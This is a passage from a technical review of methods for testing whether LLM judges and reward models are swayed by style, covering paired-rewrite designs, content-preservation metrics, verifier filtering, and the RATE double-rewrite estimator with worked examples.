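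The phrase "not X, but Y" is not a flaw just because it appears often. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just reported that a faster processor didn't help. The same sentence is out of place if nobody has mentioned the processor, and redundant if the answer has already ruled it out. Peng and colleagues first check whether the sentence is false, misattributes a view or disrupts the passage. If not, they check whether the context gives a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it adds anything.

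Of 307 uses by the commercial models, 45.9% served a purpose, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were defective. A filter that removed every instance would therefore delete almost as many useful corrections as unneeded ones.

For each use, they made two small edits. One changed the order to "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and the other kept only Y. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the original answer with each edited one in both orders. Their verdicts became a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a strong preference for the original and 0.5 is a tie. The measure of interest is

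sensitivity = (average score where the phrase served a purpose) − (average score where nothing in the context called for it)

A judge that favored the phrase more where it served a purpose would have a positive sensitivity. When Claude compared the original with the version that kept only Y, it gave the original an average of 0.632 where the phrase served a purpose and 0.630 where nothing called for it, a sensitivity of 0.002. GPT's sensitivity was −0.002, and the results for the reordered version were equally close to zero.

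In a passage about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the writer rejects an explanation no one had suggested, that the title matters because Messi "finally won". An LLM judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it anyway because it read smoothly and passionately.

Instead of using a human baseline, this design handles off-target changes by subtracting the average score for one kind of passage from the average for the other. Claude's score of 0.63 could partly reflect clumsy editing, since the original is always the unedited text, but the subtraction cancels that effect if the edits are equally clumsy in both kinds of passage. The difference then shows whether the judge distinguishes the passages, without depending on a panel's taste.

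The result depends on the labels, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced before people audited them, so the same model was both labeler and judge. When two annotators with training in linguistics independently labeled 100 cases, they agreed on the main category in 77. Mislabeled passages would make the two averages more alike and could hide some sensitivity. The samples are also too small to rule out a difference of about 0.03 for Claude. GPT barely preferred the original, averaging 0.519 where nothing called for the phrase, so its preference had little room to vary. Peng and colleagues did not ask readers whether the unneeded phrases bothered them.

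### A request for every style

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) keep the candidate answers fixed and change the request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and organization. A model then compared the four answers and wrote a prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be best. In a task about what armed robbery is, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, so the correct answer is terse and formal. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, so the correct answer is long and chatty.

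With a separate prompt for each answer, a fixed preference for one style gives no advantage. Suppose that prompt x₁ suits answer y₁ and prompt x₂ suits answer y₂. The reward model R should favor y₁ in one case and y₂ in the other, and its total margin is

[R(x₁, y₁) − R(x₁, y₂)] + [R(x₂, y₂) − R(x₂, y₁)]

If R gives y₂ a bonus for its lists regardless of the prompt, the bonus lowers one bracket and raises the other by the same amount. A bonus for better grammar or an extra fact also cancels if it does not depend on the prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of these comparisons right.

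The best of 24 reward model setups, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, got 69.97% right. The best result for ranking the correct answer above all three others was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. These scores show some ability to match style to a request, but they don't isolate it. Zhou and Li report accuracy instead of the total margin, and a large enough bonus for one style can outweigh a correct reading of the prompt. A reward model with a strong fixed preference for one style could therefore get the same score as one that barely detects which style was requested.

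Some of the errors also come from rankings that change when the prompt is reworded. Each prompt had two paraphrases, and the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers the same way for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

Length and content can also distinguish the correct answer from the others in this test. The tersest answers averaged 528 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the most verbose averaged 1,117. The prompts often specify content as well as style. The workshop prompt calls for examples that teenagers can relate to and for the consequences of the crime, and the terse legal definition contains neither. A reward model could choose the right answer there from its content alone, regardless of tone.

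## How can evaluators check that only the intended feature changed?

Evaluators can compare each rewrite with its original, by computer or by eye. They can also search a whole dataset for other features that separate the two sets of answers. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, notes that in some earlier tests of automatic judges, researchers assumed that their edits did no harm. In others, they checked a small sample by hand or did not verify their rewritten texts.

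### Measuring whether the content survived

Content preservation is the degree to which a rewrite keeps everything that the target feature does not require it to change. Many of the usual measures come from research on translation and summarization. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested eight methods. One of their examples starts with the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" and gives two rewrites in a more positive tone:

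- Faithful: "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
- Wrong: "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

The simplest measure, BLEU, counts how many words and short word sequences in the rewrite also occur in the original. Only 3 of the 12 words in the faithful version occur in the headline ("of", "China" and "Brazilian"), compared with 6 of the 11 in the version with the wrong lunch guest. For two-word sequences, the counts are 1 of 11 and 3 of 10, so the wrong version scores higher on both.

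Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "lunch" gets credit for resembling "lunches". Cosine similarity compares a single embedding of each whole sentence:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

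The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Embeddings can recognize synonyms, but they don't separate a change of style from a change of fact. The faithful version can still get the lower score, because "strengthen important ties" has no counterpart in the headline, while "first lady" is fairly close in meaning to "president".

QuestEval generates questions from the texts, such as "Who had lunch with the president of China?", and checks whether the original and the rewrite give the same answers. It can catch the wrong guest only if it generates a question about the guest. Finally, an evaluator can give a language model the original, the rewrite and the requested style, and have it rate how well the rewrite preserves the rest of the content. Unlike the earlier methods, this one takes the requested change into account.

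Pauli and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure's scores and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They used existing datasets and a new set of 500 rewrites. For each original, the new set has a faithful rewrite in a very different style and a closer copy with an error, as in the headline example. The table compares the correlations on the new set with the average across five existing datasets of model-written rewrites.

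| Measure | Existing datasets | New set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the existing data, BERTScore did slightly better than the prompted model. Pauli and colleagues suggest that successful rewrites there happened to stay close to the original, so a similarity measure could appear to measure faithfulness. They built the new set to separate similarity from faithfulness, so 0.11 is not BERTScore's typical performance. It is still the more relevant figure for judge tests, because evaluators often want a strong contrast in style in those tests.

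GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the new rewrites, and the researchers wrote the other 100. Llama 3 did well on both kinds, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.90 on the generated tasks and 0.72 and 0.80 on the handwritten ones. But every sample is a single sentence, and the errors swap, drop or invent key information. These results don't show whether a prompted model would notice if a rewriter only deleted one "perhaps" from a chatbot's answer, which can have hundreds of words.

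What counts as faithful also depends on the test. The headline does not mention strengthening ties, but Pauli and colleagues accept the addition as part of the positive tone. If both texts in a pair were meant to have equal content, a judge could reasonably treat the same addition as extra information.

### A score based on token probabilities

Pauli and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only a small language model. Such a model can compute how probable each token is, given the text before it. The measure computes this probability under three instructions: rewrite the original in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. It then takes the highest of the three for each token and averages the logarithms:

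C = (1/n) Σ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

Here n is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and a score closer to 0 means better preservation. Words that create the new style should be probable under the first instruction, synonyms under the second, and copied words under the third. A word improbable under all three probably changes the content. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the score's correlation with human ratings on the new set was 0.57. On the sentiment task, which includes the headline example, it was 0.09, too low to distinguish from zero.

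Because C is an average, a single error affects it less in a longer text. If every token in a ten-token rewrite has a probability of 0.5, C is −0.69. If one wrong token has a probability of 0.001 instead, C falls to −1.31. In a 400-token rewrite, the same error would lower C only from −0.69 to −0.71. The error would be easier to find in a list of the least probable tokens than from the average. Neither method is good at finding omissions, because both use only the tokens in the rewrite.

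### Did the wrong answer become right?

A style-conflict pair needs a less demanding check, because the worse answer only has to stay worse. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for features that mislead a judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to add a candidate feature, and the feature counts as a bias if the judge then makes more mistakes. If the rewriter also corrected the answer, the program would count a sound verdict as a mistake.

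To see how often this happened, Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent. It found equivalent answers in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten ones (8.5%). Rewriting had raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven judges. Even if every additional equivalent pair caused a judge to make one more error, that would explain only 1.9 of those points. The 6.6% is still a concern because the pairs came from JudgeBench, where one answer should be right and the other wrong. Either some of the labels are wrong or the checking model is.

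The rewrites were also longer than the originals. To test whether length explained the extra errors, Lai and colleagues switched to RewardBench and cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. These are the error rates of two judges:

| Version of the worse answer | Llama judge | Mistral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to add various features | 46.4% | 54.7% |
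| The same rewrite, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten only to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same longer rewrite, cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because after the cut the error rate for the various features was still 2.2 points above the original on average. But before the cut it was about 21 points above, so cutting removed nearly 90% of the increase. This does not prove that length was responsible, because cutting also deletes whatever the rewriter added near the end and can leave an answer that stops abruptly, which makes it less attractive. The last row suggests that this matters, since both judges made fewer errors on the cut answers than on the originals. A cleaner test would have the rewriter add the features without changing the length.

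### Asking people whether quality changed

Human readers can notice changes that nobody thought to measure. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used a language model to reword answers for two of its seven features, verbosity and emotional tone. Six computer science graduate students checked 250 pairs for each feature, with three of them rating each pair. They compared each rewrite with its original on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, using a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent.

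Between 2.1% and 4.7% of the ratings for facts, logic and completeness were below 3. For overall quality, 6.3% of the ratings were below 3 for verbosity and 5.2% for tone. All the average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.02.

A low rate of degradation doesn't rule out improvement, which would be just as much of a problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* partly addresses this with an equivalence test, which excludes an average change of more than 0.30 in either direction, but it doesn't report how many ratings were above 3. For tone, the average rating for factual consistency was 3.02 even though 2.1% of the ratings were below 3, so at least about 2% must have been above 3, or about 4% if those were all 4s.

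The true rates of degradation may be higher than reported. For logic and completeness after a change of tone, the reported spread of the ratings is almost as wide as it could be with such low rates. A spread that wide would require nearly every rating to be a 1, 3 or 5 and the three annotators to agree almost perfectly, but they did not agree that closely.

An average can also hide opposite changes. The verbosity test has a longer and a shorter version of each answer, but the ratings are not reported separately for each. If the sample included both, the longer versions could have been better and the shorter ones worse, with an average still close to 3.

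The 0.30 margin is also wide compared with the effects under study. It corresponds proportionally to about 0.68 points on the judges' 1-to-10 scale. The main judge, Llama-3.1-8B, raised its average score by 0.16 for longer answers and lowered it by 0.60 for shorter ones, and the shifts for tone were +0.17 and −0.07. A change in quality large enough to justify any of these shifts could therefore pass the equivalence test. The observed averages are more reassuring than the test, since all were within 0.06 of 3.

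Reading the texts can reveal unintended changes that don't show up in the averages. In a published example, the original answer says that moss and trees are typically found in a forest. The rewrite in a more positive, scholarly tone calls them "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", although taxonomy classifies species, not their habitats. A careful judge could fairly deduct a point for this error.

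*CleanScore* (2026) rewrites test questions to find out whether models do better on the published versions than on fresh ones, and it checks the rewrites for unintended improvement as well as damage. If more than one model solves a question but fails both of its rewrites, the rewriting may have lost information. If more than one model fails the original but solves both rewrites, the rewriting may have added a hint. On ARC, a set of science questions, three questions showed the first pattern, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance, and none showed the second. The researchers read the three and found the rewrites sound. Evaluators of judges could similarly report how many rewrites people rated better, equal and worse, separately for each direction of the edit.

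### Looking for a shortcut across the whole dataset

Someone who reads pairs one at a time may miss a difference that is slight in each pair but consistent across the collection. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, looked for such differences in 2,830 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet a particular user's needs and the other to avoid meeting them. The target feature is how well an answer meets those needs, so any consistent difference in style is a possible confound.

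They first trained two simple classifiers to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones by style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures: length, average sentence length, number of sentences, variety of vocabulary, and density of punctuation. The classifiers were 61% to 65% accurate, depending on the topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

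Ma and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer can't be reliably identified from style. But the classifiers would score about 50% on a dataset with no stylistic difference, and the best reward model in their tests reached only 76%. The classifiers may also be more useful in a direct comparison than their accuracy suggests. If they labeled one answer at a time, and their scores for chosen and rejected answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, a classifier with 65% accuracy would pick the chosen answer from a pair about 71% of the time. The benchmark does contain stylistic cues to the chosen answer, but the classifiers learned them from the benchmark's own labels, so reward models may not use the same cues.

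For the second test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every answer. If reward models relied on particular phrases, their accuracy should have dropped, but for six models it changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is evidence against reliance on exact wording, but much weaker evidence against other confounds, because a paraphrase can leave length, organization and extra information largely intact. Ma and colleagues also report that the two answers in a pair shared fewer words after paraphrasing, which only means they had become less alike. Running the style classifiers again on the paraphrases would show whether the stylistic difference had disappeared.

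The paraphrase results also don't quite match the paper's main results. The reward model Skywork-V2-8B was 62.0% accurate on the original answers in this test, but it averaged 68.5% in the main results. This unexplained 6.5-point gap is three times as large as the biggest effect of paraphrasing.

Human raters scored the chosen answers far higher on personal fit, as intended, with averages of at least 4.84 out of 5 compared with at most 1.49 for the rejected ones. But they also scored the chosen answers between 0.27 and 0.67 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model with no information about the user could therefore choose correctly just by choosing the more helpful answer. Neither test could detect this confound, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the difference in quality and a classifier that uses only style would miss it.

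### Filtering with another model

Zhou and colleagues filtered JudgeBiasBench with a verifier model, deleting the pairs it misjudged. This kind of filtering can make judges with weaknesses similar to the verifier's look more robust than they are. It can also let flawed pairs through.

The best evidence for both problems comes from tests of grammar. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) used pairs of sentences in which one should sound more acceptable than the other. Between 12 and 21 people had judged each pair, and their judgments showed which labels people did not support. When three language models chose the more natural sentence in 348 English pairs, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with unsupported labels,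 while a single person caught 47%. High agreement means little here because people supported about 94.5% of the labels, so a verifier that approved every pair would have agreed with them about that often without catching any unsupported labels.

Tang and Qu tested how filtering affects scores by giving ten small open models the English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs. They filtered the pairs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated each sentence separately. Among the pairs that people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. In a Dutch replication, the accuracy gap was 13.4 points, and deleting the flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 1.6 points.

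In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's oils, acrylics and watercolors. All seven versions of the model-based check flagged the pair, but deleting it would have hidden that eight of the ten models under test wrongly preferred "médiums".

Part of the gap reflects ordinary difficulty, since the models also scored 13.7 points lower on the pairs that a single person flagged. In English and French, every model-based check produced a larger gap than one person did, but in Dutch only one of the seven checks clearly did. Filtering mainly raised all ten models' scores and hardly changed their ranking.

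An invented example shows how the same selection would affect a test of a judge. Suppose an attractive style misleads the judge in 200 of 1,000 valid pairs. It also misleads the verifier in 150 of them, and the verifier deletes those 150. If the judge and verifier fail independently, about 30 of the deleted pairs also mislead the judge, and its failure rate on the remaining 850 is still about 20% (170/850). If 120 of the deleted pairs also mislead the judge, the rate falls to 9.4% (80/850), and the judge appears about half as biased even though it has not changed.

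It therefore matters how much different models' failures overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Using a different type of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

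More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic check whether AI agents' work met written requirements, and the models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. Even that may be more overlap than chance would produce. If two verifiers each failed independently on 15% of cases, both would fail on 2.25% and at least one on 27.75%, an overlap of 8%. Using a verifier from another developer should reduce the distortion, but it may not remove it.

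A filter can unintentionally hide a bias. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that a verifier tended to choose the option labeled "A". Keeping only the responses with an explicit answer marker removed 22% to 63% of them, and the preference was no longer visible in the rest. The correct option was "A" about equally often in the kept and removed responses, so the difference came from the verifier's behavior, and the filter had mostly removed the responses that reflected the bias.

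Keeping only the pairs that fool a model distorts a test in the opposite direction. Lai and colleagues built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, by generating 6,200 rewritten pairs and keeping the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 of these (12%) because the two answers were equivalent. Such pairs pass the filter easily, since any verdict on them can count as a mistake. The filter also discarded most of the pairs that had not fooled Qwen3-32B, so a judge's error rate on the remaining pairs overstates how often style misleads it.

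Researchers studied this kind of selection before LLM judges were common. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that models could fall in rank, but never rose, when the filter used the same pretrained model they were built on. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that such a filter can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model has already mastered them.

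Hard pairs include both the most revealing tests and the worst labels. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of model-written conversations, the researchers read 120 of 703 pairs and found that the ambiguous and mislabeled ones clustered among the hardest. Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model flags to human reviewers instead of deleting them. Gemini flagged 426 of their French pairs, and people supported the intended label for 341 of them. Reviewers would also have to read some of the accepted pairs, because Gemini did not flag 27 of the 112 French pairs with unsupported labels.

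## Can rewriting twice cancel the unwanted changes?

Reber and colleagues propose a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which aims to give both answers in a pair the same unwanted changes. A language model rewrites an answer to flip the target feature, say from short to long, then rewrites the result to flip it back. The evaluator compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have the rewriter's spelling, formatting and phrasing, so these should affect both scores about equally.

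### Three estimates of one effect

The simplest estimate of a feature's effect needs no rewriter:

naive = (average score of answers with the feature) − (average score of answers without it)

This mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. A single-rewrite estimate avoids that by comparing each answer with its own rewrite. Let R(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For one answer, the single-rewrite estimate is

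R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if y lacks it

The double-rewrite estimate puts a rewrite of the rewrite in place of the original:

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

The version with the feature always comes first, so a positive number means the reward model scores that version higher. The average over all the answers estimates the average treatment effect.

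The film reviews whose typos GPT-4o corrected while changing the opening letter show the difference. An opening vowel should not affect the score, so the correct estimate is zero. These are the scores of two of the reviews:

| Original (vowel) | First rewrite (consonant) | Second rewrite (vowel) | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
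| −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

For the first review, the single rewrite makes the opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, but that difference comes entirely from the typos. The double rewrite compares two corrected texts and shows no effect. For the second review, the single rewrite happens to be right and the double rewrite is off by 0.1. The errors are expected to cancel only on average, so one pair is weak evidence for or against the method.

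Reber and colleagues also list ten reviews from this test with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Three of the reviews began with a vowel and contained typos. Averaged over those three, the single-rewrite estimate is −0.021 and the double-rewrite estimate is below 0.001 in absolute value. The single-rewrite error is large relative to the scores, which lie between 0.05 and 0.11.

In two of the three, however, GPT-4o never changed the first letter to a consonant. Its "consonant" version of a review that opened with "Up until the last 20 minutes" opened with "Until the last 20 minutes". Something other than the vowel must have changed the score there, which is good evidence against single rewrites but no evidence for double ones. If the feature never changes, the double-rewrite estimate will be close to zero for any reward model, even one with a strong preference for vowels. Only the third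 review, which went from "Imagine" to "Picture" and back to "Imagine", is a fair test of both methods. Its single-rewrite estimate is −0.032 and its double-rewrite estimate is −0.001.

An evaluator can't judge a rewriter by whether the second rewrite restores the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which has models edit documents and then undo the edits, warns that a poor or trivial first edit may be easy to reverse and so earn a high score. The evaluator also needs to check that the first rewrite changed the feature.

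### Why the errors should cancel

To explain the cancellation, Reber and colleagues divide an answer's properties into three groups. W is the target feature, Z covers what the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, and ξ covers what it may change by accident, such as grammar and word choice. They then make two assumptions.

The first is that the accidental changes add to the score without interacting with the rest:

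R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Both parts may also depend on the prompt, which the formula omits. The second assumption is that each rewrite replaces ξ with a new value drawn at random from the rewriter's typical output. That value must not depend on how the text looked before or on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature.

Let b be the average of B over those habits. On average, the scores are then

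rewrite with the feature: A(1, Z) + b

rewrite without the feature: A(0, Z) + b

Subtracting one score from the other leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the feature on that answer. The evaluator doesn't need to know b or list the accidental changes. If the scores are bounded and the answers are a random sample that includes answers with and without the feature, the estimate has no systematic error. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

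In the same notation, if the original's value of B is o, a single rewrite adds an error of b − o to the estimate when the original lacks the feature and subtracts b − o when the original has it. With equal numbers of both kinds of originals, all equally untidy, these errors would cancel without a second rewrite. They could not cancel in the typo test, because only the reviews that began with a vowel had added typos.

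The first assumption fails when attributes interact. Suppose a reward model gives long answers an extra 0.5 points if they are tidy but only 0.1 if they are full of typos. The double rewrite compares tidy texts, so its estimate of the effect of length is 0.5 even if most of the original answers were full of typos. That estimate is correct for GPT-4o's prose but too high for the original answers.

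The second assumption has some indirect support. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in a row. The results converged on a small set of recurring versions, and alternating between prompts or models disturbed the pattern only slightly. Models evidently tend strongly to move different texts toward similar wording. But the first rewrite in RATE usually starts from another author's text and the second starts from the rewriter's own, so the first may retain more of the original's quirks.

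The second assumption could be tested with a third rewrite that flips the feature again, giving it the same value as in the first rewrite. If the assumption holds, the first and third rewrites should have the same average score. The test would miss errors that depend on the direction of the flip, because both rewrites flip the feature in the same direction.

### What happened in the experiments

In an experiment on length, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, so reviews classified as positive scored highly. Length alone does not make a review more positive, so its true effect should be near zero. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews, varying how strongly length and sentiment were correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative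 one was short. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate showed a large effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

An estimator that always returned zero would also pass that test. Another experiment therefore used a feature that should raise the score, helpfulness. It measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 answers while gradually increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, especially the double one. This shows that misleading correlations in the data barely affect the rewriting estimates, but not that those estimates are the right size. The single rewrite did almost as well as the double, so the experiment mainly supports rewriting over comparing groups, and the case for a second rewrite depends on examples like the typos.

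The choice of method changed the conclusions about real reward models. The naive estimate overstated the preference for length in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a widely used model from 2024. The Korean company NCSOFT had designed another reward model, OffsetBias, to correct biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, OffsetBias removed this preference, but the preference had been smaller to begin with, so the training had achieved less than the naive comparison suggested. OffsetBias had also started to penalize complex answers. ArmoRM did not have this side effect.

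The size of the drop for FsfairX is less certain than its direction. The double rewrite still exaggerates the preference for length if GPT-4o's longer versions contain new facts, but understates it if they contain tedious filler that FsfairX scores lower. The second possibility is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models scored verbose versions of correct math solutions below short wrong ones.

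Single and double rewrites also gave very different estimates on ELI5, a collection of answers to everyday questions. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their ArmoRM scores, and the average effect of length over these eight is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double one. The gap alone doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

One answer, printed in full, explains why shaking a limb after a stretch feels good:

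| Version | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (short) | 71 | 0.113 |
| First rewrite (long) | 117 | 0.127 |
| Second rewrite (short) | 56 | 0.138 |

Length adds 0.013 to the score by the single-rewrite estimate but subtracts 0.011 by the double-rewrite estimate. The estimates may differ partly because both rewrites repair a clumsy sentence in the original, about nerves "whose purpose is to resist the stretch by opposing muscles to contract", so the single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of that repair. The two estimates also measure different changes in length, because the instruction to make the text shorter didn't specify by how much, and the second rewrite overshot the original length by 15 words. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* makes a similar point about requests to improve a text's style: many results would satisfy such a request, so no instruction can reliably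 undo it.

### When adding and removing are different jobs

The second assumption is the one most likely to fail when the attribute being changed is length. Spelling can be corrected in the same way whether an answer is being lengthened or shortened, but lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it.

To see what this does to the estimate, let b₁ be the average contribution of the accidental changes when the rewriter adds the feature, and b₀ their contribution when it removes the feature. The average scores of the two rewrites become

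rewrite with the feature: A(1, Z) + b₁

rewrite without the feature: A(0, Z) + b₀

and the double-rewrite estimate becomes

[A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)] + (b₁ − b₀)

The remaining bias is b₁ − b₀. It has the same sign whether the original was long or short, so balancing or enlarging the sample does not reduce it.

In an invented example, length itself adds 0.1 points, so a short answer scores 2.0 and a longer version of the same answer scores 2.1. The rewriter's polish adds 0.5 in both directions. Lengthening also adds a fact worth 0.4 points, and shortening removes one worth 0.3. Then b₁ = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and b₀ = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

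| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0 | 3.0 (long) | 2.2 (short) | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Long | 2.1 | 2.2 (short) | 3.0 (long) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Average | | | | +0.45 | +0.8 |

The double rewrite has removed the 0.5 points for polish but none of the 0.7 points for facts, so its estimate of the effect is eight times too large. The single-rewrite average is off by 0.35, half as much. The error is halved in this way whenever the sample has as many long originals as short ones and they start out equally tidy. The single rewrite then has a bias of (b₁ − b₀)/2, because one side of each comparison is an original, which has no such error. An evaluator who expects the rewriter to add and drop facts, and has a balanced sample of tidy answers, could do better with one rewrite than with two.

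The amount of bias in practice depends on which changes survive the second rewrite. In one of the ELI5 samples, the original list of advantages of solid-state drives includes only "Smaller form factors available", and the final short version adds that these suit compact devices. If the long version also contains this detail, it cancels, as a corrected typo would. But if the rewriter adds a fact to the long version and then deletes it from the short one, the fact does not cancel because only the long version contains it.

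In the eight ELI5 samples, the effect of rewriting twice seems to depend on the order of the rewrites. All four short originals scored higher after being lengthened and then shortened, by 0.025 on average. The four long originals were shortened first and then lengthened. Two scored higher and two lower, with an average drop of 0.009. If rewriting only polished the answers, both groups should have improved, unless the long answers were more polished to begin with. The long answers may also have lost details when shortened that the rewriter couldn't restore. Eight answers are too few to be sure, but anyone with the full dataset could run the same comparison on thousands.

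Lost content distorts the estimate most when the target feature is helpfulness. One original summarized a conversation about treatment options for anxiety. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o cut it to "There are pills and talking." Told to make that more helpful, it asked the user for more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.117 with a single rewrite but −0.007 with a double rewrite, as if the reward model scored helpful responses slightly lower. In another sample, about changing the clocks in British Columbia, GPT-4o thanked the reader for sharing their thoughts in the second rewrite.

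Across the eight published helpfulness samples, the average is 0.033 with a single rewrite and 0.004 with a double rewrite. The double-rewrite average probably reflects the rewriter more than ArmoRM. Reber and colleagues did not show GPT-4o the prompts, which they acknowledge could be a problem for an attribute like helpfulness. They also warn that models trained for safety resist making a text unhelpful, and that GPT-4o tended to answer a text phrased as a question until they told it not to.

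The second rewrite can overshoot in another way if the original was neutral. One answer called bouillabaisse a "great example" of seafood soup but was labeled as negative in sentiment. The positive rewrite called the soup a "wonderful example", and the negative one called it a "disappointing example". The scores were 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The double rewrite therefore gives an effect of +0.052, which looks like a strong preference for positive sentiment, but the reward model may have scored the negative rewrite lower simply because "disappointing example" is odd wording in an answer about soup. Reber and colleagues say they read samples to look for such cases.

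### Is removing a feature harder than adding it?

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measures this more directly. It trains a model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, for example because the preferred answer addresses the question before giving context. To test an explanation, GPT-5-mini adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

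Two models graded the edits on 50 pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the rewriter changed only what it should:

| Instructions to the rewriter | Grader | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Plain request | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Request with the relevant passages marked | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Request with the relevant passages marked | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

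When the rewriter was given only a plain request, removing a behavior caused more unwanted changes than adding one, which violates the second assumption. Pointing the rewriter to the relevant passages cut the gap from more than a point to about 0.3 points. Some of that improvement may come from easier cases, because the guided procedure also discards behaviors that don't clearly distinguish the two answers. The grades measure how clean an edit was, not how far its flaws moved the reward model's score, so they don't give a value for b₁ − b₀.

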